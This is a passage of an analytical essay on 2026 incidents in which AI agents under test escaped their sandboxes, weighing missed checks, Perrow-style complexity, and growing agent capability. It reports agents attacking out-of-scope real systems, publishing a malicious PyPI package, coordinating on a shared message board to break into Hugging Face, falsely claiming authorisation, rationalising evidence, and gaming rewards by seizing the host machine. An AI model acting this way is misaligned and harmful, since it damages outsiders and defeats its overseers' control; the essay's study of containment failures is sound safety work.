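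The remaining mistakes, about half, were values that the software accepts. A firewall rule that lets a sandbox reach any address is a mistake of this kind. Its syntax is valid, so a checker would pass it unless somebody had already specified that the sandbox must stay closed. Yin and colleagues also found that between 21.7 and 57.3 percent of misconfigurations involved settings outside the system they were examining, some of them on different machines. Anthropic was in a similar position, because the relevant setting was on Irregular's side.

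Other errors escape notice because the program doesn't use the setting for a long time. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined 182 settings that control recovery, backups, error logging and similar functions in six mature programs. The researchers read the code to see whether each program checked the settings at startup, then confirmed the gaps by entering wrong values and triggering the failures. For 37 of the settings, an error could go undetected at startup and cause damage later. At one storage company, such latent errors made up 47.6 percent of customers' configuration issues but 75 percent of the severe ones.

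Xu, Jin and colleagues also built a tool that finds the code that will later use a setting and runs a harmless version of that code at startup. It caught more than 75 percent of 58 real latent errors. Of these errors, 37 had not been exposed before, so the sample is not a random draw from failures in the field. A connection test applies the same idea to a sandbox by trying to reach outside it before each run, when a failure does no harm.

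*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. The researchers reproduced 73 of them by hand. Most of the failures required more than one event, usually in a particular order. But for 58 percent of the 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, simple tests of the error-handling code could have found the underlying fault. In some cases that code was empty or contained a note from the programmer to finish it later.

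A failure with a complicated history can still have a simple remedy. OpenAI's case partly fits this pattern, because the agents' route to Hugging Face was long and inventive but began with a shared credential that let them store files. The comparison is loose, however, because Yuan and colleagues worked from databases meant for software bugs, where misconfigurations seldom appear. By their figures, only about 7 percent of the failures involved one. Their study supports the general claim that skilled teams leave out simple tests, but it supports claims about network settings only indirectly.

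### Hindsight

Any missed check looks obvious once its absence has done damage. People reading about the incidents now see the one check that would have mattered, but not the many others that the testers also left out without harm.

Oppenheimer and colleagues describe an omission that looked reasonable beforehand. One of the services they studied kept its failure records in a database, and a configuration problem had stopped the tape backups for a year and a half. Fixing them was a low priority because a second machine held a copy. Then the disk with the original failed, and later that evening an operator who had not heard about the failure wiped the machine with the copy. The researchers count the neglected backup as an operator error, but "arguably" an understandable one. AISI's decision to leave its network open seems similar, in that the reasoning was sound until the facts it relied on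 changed.

Studies that ask which precautions would have helped have the same weakness. Oppenheimer and colleagues tried to limit it by crediting a technique only when operators could reasonably have used it. They counted replaying old user requests after a software change, but not inventing a bizarre combination of inputs that happened to trigger the failure. They also warn that the tests that would have helped most are hard to write, and that engineers have to rewrite them whenever the service changes. Sandboxes are easier in this respect, because engineers can check whether a machine can reach the internet in much the same way for every agent test.

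A better answer to the worry about hindsight is to use a check to find errors that have not yet caused a known failure, as several of the researchers did. Yuan and colleagues turned what they had learned into three simple rules and ran a program that applied them to nine widely used systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found, even though they already used good bug-finding tools.

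*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar test for settings. A tool reads a program's source code to infer which values each setting accepts, then deliberately supplies wrong ones. In one commercial storage system and six open-source programs, it inferred about 3,800 rules and found 743 cases in which the program handled a mistake badly, for example by crashing or failing silently. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of them by publication. Hindsight can't explain results like these, because the checks were run before the problems were known.

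Nobody has published a comparable exercise for AI test environments, such as a count of open paths that a connection test found before any agent did. The next best evidence is what the testers thought important before anything went wrong. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it takes no hindsight to think that someone should have confirmed this. AISI used finer network controls in its other evaluations, which shows that it thought them worth having.

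The hindsight objection is much stronger for the incident in which Irregular's invented company name matched a real domain. A year earlier, few people would have considered it an essential precaution to search for matching domains before every run.

OpenAI's rebuilt proxy is even harder to reconcile with the view that known practices would have prevented the incidents. A simple connection test would have passed less than two days before agents got out through the proxy. Cutting the proxy off from the internet while such agents could reach it would have worked, and OpenAI could perhaps have done this by loading it with approved packages beforehand. That is also a known kind of precaution, but it would have been harder to apply because many tasks need packages that nobody can list in advance.

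### Why organisations skip checks they know

Calling the checks "known" doesn't explain why several capable organisations left them out. A single fault at Irregular may account for five of the incidents, which would partly explain it. But Anthropic and AISI each lacked adequate live monitoring of their tests, and that problem did not come from a shared supplier.

Defenders of the practices view can reply that incentives, deadlines and ownership are practices too. An organisation decides how long a test may take, who signs off on the network, and whether anyone faces consequences for skipping a step. If those arrangements lead people to skip an easy check, the organisation can change them.

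Xu and colleagues (2016) give several reasons why administrators seldom test configurations thoroughly. Some lack the skills and some choose convenience, but the researchers think the more basic reason is that administrators do not know how and when the software uses each setting. Administrators instead start the system, run a few small jobs and see whether it seems to work. People testing AI agents do roughly the same thing when they run a trial task, get a score and move on. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of research on human factors in security, adds optimism bias to the possible causes of misconfiguration. It also cites evidence that shame makes people less willing to disclose security errors, which helps the errors persist.

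Deadlines probably played a part at Irregular, although the company does not blame its schedule. The connection test takes a few seconds, but asking a customer what it believes about the network takes much longer, which matters when a round of testing has to finish within two or three days.

Ownership may matter more. Irregular built the network and Anthropic wrote the prompt that described it, so each could assume the other had checked that the prompt matched the network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar attitude among software developers, who often treat configuration errors as "users' faults". One program they tested crashed if an administrator set a certain value above 16, a limit the manual did not mention. The developer refused to change the code or the manual, arguing that the setting was invalid. But the developers of another program, Squid, immediately fixed the problems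 the researchers reported.

Oppenheimer and colleagues found the same gap between two organisations. An outside company that supplied part of the portal's service restricted which addresses could connect and accidentally shut out the portal's users. Poor communication between the two made the fault hard to diagnose. The researchers expected such problems to become more common as services came to depend on each other. In that case, at least, the mistake blocked access that people needed, so somebody was bound to notice.

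System operators also point to responsibility. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) used interviews, a focus group and then an anonymous survey to find out what operators saw as the root causes. The survey drew 221 valid answers, according to *Lets fix the weakest link* (Dietrich, 2018). TU Delft's *Simple human errors often cause cyber security breaches* lists the most important remedies from the work as truly blameless postmortems, a rule that a second person checks each change, and clear lines of responsibility. These are opinions about what would help rather than measurements of the remedies' effects.

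The reply rescues the practices view but risks making it untestable. If every pressure on an organisation counts as a practice, no failure could count against the view, because some other arrangement might always have been better. The view stays testable if a practice has to be something that a person could have named beforehand and given to someone to do. That rules out "Be less rushed" but allows "Before each run, a named engineer at the customer tries to reach the internet from the sandbox and records the result."

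Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI already knew that networks should match their descriptions and that somebody should watch a dangerous test, so another list of good practices would probably do little for organisations like these. Blocking a run until the connection test has passed would do more, because skipping the check would then take more effort than doing it.

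## The case that complex systems keep producing such failures

A proponent of the complexity view can accept that a compulsory connection test would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments and still expect more failures, because the next one may have a cause the test doesn't cover. AISI comes close to this position when it writes that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely".

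The view that complex systems keep producing such failures is much older than AI testing, and its main texts concern reactors, hospitals, ferries and a space shuttle. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have accidents however hard people try to avoid them. The physician Richard Cook, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how faults build up in ordinary work without the people involved recognising the danger. Their claim is weaker than Perrow's and fits AI testing better.

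### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's theory began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article summarising the theory, that four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as their training required, which made the situation worse, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

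Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of the system. One is *interactive complexity*, the tendency of parts to affect each other in ways that nobody designed, or that everyone but the designer has forgotten. How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a page of extracts from Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, describes a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew could not have known that a slight bump had opened a path for oil from the cargo tank to the engine room.

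In a *tightly coupled* system, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. The processes are fast and nobody can pause them. Steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little spare time, staff or material. Backups help only if designers planned them in advance.

Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a *system accident*, in which small failures combine unexpectedly and spread faster than anyone can understand them. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, however often they occur. He writes, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." *Component failure accidents*, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, are far more common, and people could have prevented them.

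Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, also gives a reason to be wary when an organisation describes its own accident as a simple operational failure. Owners and managers like to call an accident "discrete", meaning that one thing went wrong and they can fix it, because then nobody asks whether the whole system is at fault. The company that built the reactor did this two months after the accident, when it blamed the operators. But Perrow adds that owners would even prefer to call an accident a freak event that nobody could have guarded against, and talk of complexity can support that claim too. Irregular calls its field "deeply complex" in the post that explains its own misconfiguration.

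### Faults that build up in ordinary work

*How Complex Systems Fail* sets out 18 short propositions, which Cook wrote mainly with medicine in mind. Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, so no single fault is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the systems can keep running with many faults. The mixture of faults changes constantly as technology and working arrangements change. Cook concludes that accidents have no single root cause. He also thinks that the usual repairs achieve little, because they block a sequence of events that was already very unlikely to happen again. They also make the system more complicated, which creates places where new faults can go unnoticed.

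The incidents in Irregular's environments only partly fit this account. Each one needed several things to go wrong, but the open network mattered far more than the rest. The mixture of faults also changed too slowly to make a repeat unlikely, since the same kind of fault kept leading to incidents for months.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how defences weaken. People have some freedom in how they work. Management pushes them to save money, and they look for ways to save effort. Through many small adjustments, their habits move towards the boundary of safe operation. They would notice if they broke a system's only defence, but when there are several, breaking one has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which defences other people have already weakened, perhaps in another department or company.

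Rasmussen's main example is the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, each trying to be efficient in their own area. None of them could see how the decisions would combine to make the ship capsize.

Anthropic and Irregular seem to have been in a similar position, with the safety of each company's choice depending on what the other had done. Anthropic could safely tell a model that it was offline if Irregular had closed the network. Irregular could leave the network open with much less danger if Anthropic knew it was open and had written the prompt accordingly.

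Irregular's short turnarounds are the kind of pressure Rasmussen describes, although there is no evidence that anyone skipped a particular check to save time. Irregular also varies the parameters between simulations, so a setup that an engineer checked for one batch may differ slightly from the one used in the next. Nobody can inspect every combination by hand. This makes an obscure error in a scenario more excusable than an open network, which is easy to test for.

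*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of this drift. The simulation reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described, so the mechanism is at least coherent. However, the modellers built the pressures in from the start, so the result is weak evidence that real organisations drift this way.

Vaughan's evidence comes from NASA. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in January 1986, engineers had found that earlier flights damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, recounts that they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules, but told Times Higher Education that their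 actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules". This complicates the practices view, because people can follow all their organisation's procedures and still take dangerous risks.

AISI's decision about internet access looks like normalised deviance, except that NASA received warnings and explained them away, while AISI has not described any earlier warnings from its open network. Its judgement stayed the same while the models improved, so in Rasmussen's terms the boundary moved towards AISI. Similarly, AISI had not specifically told agents in its prompts to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Revisiting these decisions for each more capable model would have had a better chance of catching the problems than looking more closely at past anomalies, which might have found nothing.

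OpenAI's handling of its package proxy is closer to Vaughan's pattern, since staff saw agents misusing the proxy and judged that the run could continue. But this lasted for weeks, whereas NASA accepted damage to its seals for years.

Rasmussen still thinks organisations should try to prevent failures. He doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt and use them up, and he thinks safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps pushing. He thinks the most promising approach is to identify the boundary and make it visible to the people working near it. A connection test does this for a sandbox. The complexity view and the practices view therefore support some of the same measures, and differ mainly on how much will still go wrong afterwards.

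### AI testing on Perrow's two axes

Perrow charted systems by their interactions, from linear to complex, and their coupling, from loose to tight. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so a failure spreads but is easy to understand. Assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled. Universities and research and development firms are complex but loosely coupled. Surprising interactions are common in a university, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

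Perrow's criteria give a fairly clear result for AI testing:

| Perrow's criterion | AI test environments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared connections between parts | Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same proxy and credential | Complex |
| Feedback loops | Agents used notes and accounts that earlier agents had left behind | Complex |
| Indirect information | Staff learn what happened mainly from long logs full of intended attacks | Complex |
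| Limited understanding | Nobody can list in advance everything a new model will try | Complex |
| Possibility of delay | Testers can end a run and usually lose only its results | Loose |
| Choice of order and method | Testers can reorder most tests or replace one with another | Loose |
| Slack | Machines are easy to replace, but time before a release is short | Mixed |
| Backups that nobody planned | A suspicious maintainer and PyPI's security both limited the harm | Loose |

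The message board on OpenAI's proxy is probably the best example of interactive complexity. The permission to store files linked agents that should have been separate, much as the gash in the tanker linked the oil to the engine room.

Irregular's invented company name is another example. Perrow notes that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment. A stranger who registers a domain can change what an existing test scenario does without either the stranger or the testers knowing. Irregular also reports that one model strayed to a site whose name was only somewhat similar and found credentials posted publicly there. A search for exact matches to the invented name would not have found that site.

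AI test runs are loosely coupled, mainly because testers can stop them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. Perrow's description of tight coupling includes processes that people can't turn off and failed parts that they can't isolate, and test runs generally have neither. AI testing therefore belongs near universities and research firms on Perrow's chart, where his theory does not make accidents inevitable.

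But people can only stop a run if they know something is wrong, and AISI took up to three days to notice. Harm can also continue outside the test after a run ends. Stopping the model that published a malicious package on PyPI would not have removed the package from systems that had already installed it. So the test itself is loosely coupled, but an agent's actions can be quite tightly coupled to their effects on outsiders.

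The millennium bug caused many computer systems to fail when the year 2000 arrived, but Perrow observes that the failures stayed isolated because the systems, though tightly coupled internally, were only loosely connected to each other. A sandbox should provide the same kind of separation, which is lost if there is an open path between the sandbox and other systems.

Loose coupling also has a drawback, because an organisation may have plenty of time to act and still lack the information it needs. Perrow warned in 1981 that "loose coupling muffles warnings". In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, but Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity and its operators found the cause in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging it to alert other plants. The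 memo passed from one department to another amid misunderstandings and unanswered questions, and the company sent out the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident. Much the same happened at OpenAI with the news of the message board.

This is a serious qualification, but it still doesn't make such failures inevitable. How long a bad run goes unnoticed depends mostly on monitoring, which testers can improve. Reactor operators have far less control over the speed of events.

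Most of the AI incidents also fail a condition that Perrow sets. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and things go wrong anyway. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because of management failures. In the encyclopedia article, he adds that the purest system accident happens without any pressure to produce. A test with a deadline of two or three days, on a network where nobody tried to make an outbound connection, falls far short of these conditions.

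By Perrow's own standards, most of the 2026 incidents were preventable component failures. The escape through OpenAI's rebuilt proxy is the best candidate for a system accident, because staff had just tried to secure the proxy. But the proxy was still connected to the internet, so another escape was partly foreseeable.

### The dispute over normal accident theory

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which ones, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects and offers policymakers little. Perrow would accept that system accidents are a small category. The charge of vagueness is more serious, because nobody can test a theory whose terms can stretch to fit any result.

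Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly by how often they had accidents. Calling AI testing tightly coupled because it has had several accidents would be the same mistake. But Perrow also cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who measured both properties in the petroleum industry and, by his account, found support for his theory. The theory can therefore be tested, at least within one industry. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) reports that other theories have largely replaced Perrow's in safety science, but defends the idea of a normal incident as useful even to people who reject the details of his theory.

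One of these rivals came from researchers who studied organisations with unusually good records. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. All three did dangerous work far more reliably than theories of organisation would predict. Members of this school credit habits such as constant attention to small failures, a high priority on safety, and respect for the knowledge of people on the spot, which on a carrier means that even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

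*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both schools misdescribe the systems they discuss. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. The organisations that high reliability researchers studied also had nearly complete technical knowledge and processes that changed slowly. AI testers have neither advantage, because they get a new model every few months and run the tests to find out what it can do. Even if they copied all of an aircraft carrier's habits, they might not match its safety record.

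The rule about landings does apply to test runs, however. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor may only abort a landing, never approve one, and that aborting almost always leads to a safe state. The sailor therefore doesn't need to see the whole situation. Ending a test run can't undo what an agent has already done outside the test environment, but it will seldom make things worse. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the run of 27 June safely without understanding the agents' messages.

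Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow classifies whole industries when he should classify designs. They cite nuclear weapons, which Perrow rates as complex and tightly coupled but which have never detonated by accident in more than 60 years. They also cite refineries, chemical plants and mines, which have many accidents even though, on their reading, Perrow's chart puts them in safer positions. Some of these examples don't count against Perrow. He lists chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, separately from ordinary manufacturing, and he attributes most mining accidents to failed components.

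The objection to sorting by industry is stronger, and it applies to AI testing too. A single container with no network connection has very little in common with OpenAI's proxy and its many workloads. The description "complex and loosely coupled" fits AI testing as a whole only roughly, and testers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled a particular environment is.

The best argument against inevitability comes from *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), which accepts that backups add complexity and can cause accidents. At one experimental reactor in Michigan, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts or limit the damage, just as they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might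 sink.

For a sandbox, this could mean deleting a network route or cutting the package proxy off from the internet. It also addresses Cook's worry about repairs, because deleting a route leaves fewer parts that can interact. Such changes usually reduce efficiency somewhat, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, and may also make a hacking test less realistic.

Scott Sagan gave Perrow's theory its most detailed defence in his study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan tested the cases against both theories and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Sagan added two explanations. People facing great uncertainty can consider only part of what matters, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests, so they often learn little from accidents or learn the wrong thing.

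These additions are plausible, but Hopkins objects that expansions like these, which bring in interest groups and power, replace the original theory instead of extending it. That seems right, since self-interest could prevent learning just as well in a simple, loosely coupled system. It could explain, without reference to complexity, why an AI company plays down an incident.

Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. Leveson and colleagues observe that one reader of Sagan's cases may see a series of lucky escapes and another a robust system whose defences held. The maintainer's refusal of the malicious code from AISI's test is open to both readings, but luck is the better one because the maintainer was an outsider to the test and not part of AISI's containment.

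### What would count against the complexity view

Cook's and Rasmussen's arguments are hard to refute after the fact, because an investigator can nearly always find several contributing faults and some pressure to save time or money. But people can check Rasmussen's further claim that if a safety measure had removed the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later.

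The complexity view could be tested if the main AI testers closed their networks by default, tried to connect outwards before every run, and recorded each open path that they or their agents found. If Rasmussen is right, open paths would keep turning up at a substantial rate, mostly through routes that the checks don't cover. If the number fell to a small fraction of its starting level within a year or two, while models kept improving and the environments became no simpler, that would be strong evidence against the view. It would also count against the view if most new incidents had familiar causes and happened at organisations that had not adopted the checks.

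Testers could get evidence sooner on whether complexity is the main cause by comparing environments. If it is, sandboxes with proxies, several networks and outside partners should be open by mistake much more often than single machines behind one firewall rule. The comparison would have to count open paths rather than incidents, because an incident also requires an agent that looks for an open path.

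The incidents so far partly support both explanations. The repeated mistake in Irregular's environments is what one would expect if the main problem was a missing check. The second escape at OpenAI and the later setup error at AISI fit the complexity view better, because each took a new form after a repair or a promise of one. But two examples are too few to show that such failures would continue at close to the old rate.

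## The case that capable agents are the main change

An open connection does no harm until something uses it. On the agent view, sandboxes have always had unnoticed openings, and the main change is that agents now search for them and can exploit them. OpenAI comes close to this view when it calls its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to need stronger safeguards. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, argues that the problem is more than an operational failure because agents will probe whatever contains them.

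AISI's July tests come closest to an experiment on this, because seven models worked on the same open network. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five and GPT-5.6 Sol only once, while the other five models never did in 44 combined runs. The network settings can't explain that difference. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which inflates the gap, but the models probably differ too.

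Agents also seem to use small openings fairly often. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside.

People who see capable agents as the main change argue that agents have become better at finding and using openings, and often imply that agents have also become more willing to do so. These two claims need separate evidence, and the evidence on willingness is mixed.

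### Anthropic's revised account

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. The company relied heavily on Claude's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, where Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic retracted much of this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written.

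Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, so it considers the incidents more severe than past behaviour but not a new kind of failure.

To check for bias, Anthropic took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It had usually described the evidence as part of the simulation and otherwise ignored the question.

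This comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt that told the original model it was offline. A model that trusts its testers has some reason to suspect that a real-looking website is fake. But Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. The evidence that the internet was real had grown in that time, so an unbiased reader should have become more likely to acknowledge the risk.

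When asked during the attack whether its target was real, Opus 4.7, which broke into the company whose name matched the fictional one, answered yes 89 percent of the time. It also claimed to have authorisation 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently work this out when asked, but it almost never raised the question of who had authorised it on its own.

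### Replaying the incidents with changes

Anthropic tested what drove the behaviour by *resampling*. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If an edit makes the harmful action much rarer, the edited detail probably mattered.

Researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to the malicious package, then added technical signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of continuations.

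Clear statements about permission restrained the models more than signs that the systems were real. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once 90 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. With Opus 4.7, a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference. A notice on the target forbidding access cut the rate of any contact with it from about 69 to 23 percent, and the remaining contact was mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

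The reminder's fading effect may help explain why AISI's agents went out of scope even though their prompt listed the systems they could attack. When a task runs for many hours, a rule given at the start is far back in the agent's context by the time the agent needs it.

The edits and simulated replies used in resampling can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and each replay starts from a transcript in which the model may already have been misbehaving. Anthropic also used other models to grade most of the results. It is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

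### How often other models do the same

Anthropic next built simulated tests from scratch and ran eight of its models through them. In one test, a capture-the-flag task had no solution within its stated scope, and researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In another test, the model faced ordinary coding tasks that it could not complete without probing or breaking the sandbox.

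| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempted to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These percentages don't predict how often the models would do this in practice. An automated auditor ran each test and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. Some of the simulated people wrote like a language model, which may have revealed this to them.

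Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of the group, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, so willingness does not simply rise with capability. Anthropic also measured biased reasoning in models going back to Claude 4, and most of the older ones scored worse than the newest. Models have mainly become more able to act on a bad decision, for instance by working on an attack for 34 hours.

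Mythos 5 stands out partly because of a decision by its developer, Anthropic. The company trained one version with tasks it had deliberately made impossible, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained another version without those tasks, which staff found more usable, and released that one. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. An agent's willingness to go out of bounds therefore depends partly on its developer's practices, and a defender of the practices view could fairly cite this as further support.

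In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the light, generic prompt it used for research models with the prompt and harness from Codex, its coding product. It found that its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during its hacking test could drop to less than 1 percent of the baseline. "Could drop" suggests that this was one of the better results, and without the baseline rate, outsiders cannot tell how many attacks would remain. Still, a hundredfold change from instructions and software alone means that how often a model goes out of scope depends partly on its setup.

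### Tasks that nobody can solve

An agent that can finish its task has little reason to look for a way out. In several of the incidents, the agent could not finish or appeared unable to. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a conflicting network address. It then tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

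OpenAI has the best figures on this. ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, so working on a task for a long time may matter as much as the task being impossible.

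METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they assumed the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. OpenAI describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions online.

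Faulty tasks also seem to teach agents to look for ways around a problem. Models learn many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards successful attempts. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to set the time on a post, but the mock social media site it was using offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there, and the program rewarded it. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs for the model behind the intrusion.

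Anthropic tested the link by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's production models did. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments this spring for problems of this general kind, though it doesn't think such flaws are the only cause of misbehaviour.

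Giving agents a way to quit may remove much of the danger. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Broken tasks and the lack of a way to end them are ordinary testing faults, like a forgotten firewall rule. They give the agent a reason to look for unintended access, though they don't provide that access themselves.

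### Rare events in many runs

Suppose that one run in 10,000 leaves its permitted scope, which is about the upper limit Irregular gives for incidents in its advanced simulations. Each run then has a 0.9999 chance of staying in scope. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs goes out of scope is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The table also gives the chance if better instructions made such runs a hundred times rarer, roughly the improvement OpenAI reports.

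| Number of runs | One run in 10,000 leaves scope | One run in 1,000,000 leaves scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | 5% |

At this rate, a tester who did 5,000 runs would have a better than even chance of seeing no incidents, and might then reasonably think the setup safe. To keep the risk of an incident below 1 percent over 50,000 runs, the rate would have to be under about one in five million. Confirming a rate that low by observation would take roughly 15 million runs without an incident. This is the best argument for treating containment as necessary even when agents almost always behave well.

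Real runs, however, are neither identical nor independent. Testers repeat the same task many times, so one broken task can cause a cluster of incidents. Imagine that one task in 1,000 is broken and that agents leave scope in 10 percent of runs on a broken task. Agents would still leave scope in one run in 10,000 on average. But if a tester runs 50 tasks 100 times each, the chance of any incident is only about 5 percent, compared with 39 percent if the runs were independent, because most sets of 50 contain no broken task. A set with one broken task would produce about ten incidents. Anthropic's cases show some clustering, since four of its seven runs came from one evaluation.

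Agents can also influence each other. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its hacking test, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was out of scope. Multiplying 700 small probabilities, as if each agent had decided independently, would greatly underestimate the chance of such an event.

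Decisions within a run may be linked too. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 68 percent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions depend heavily on what it has already done, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

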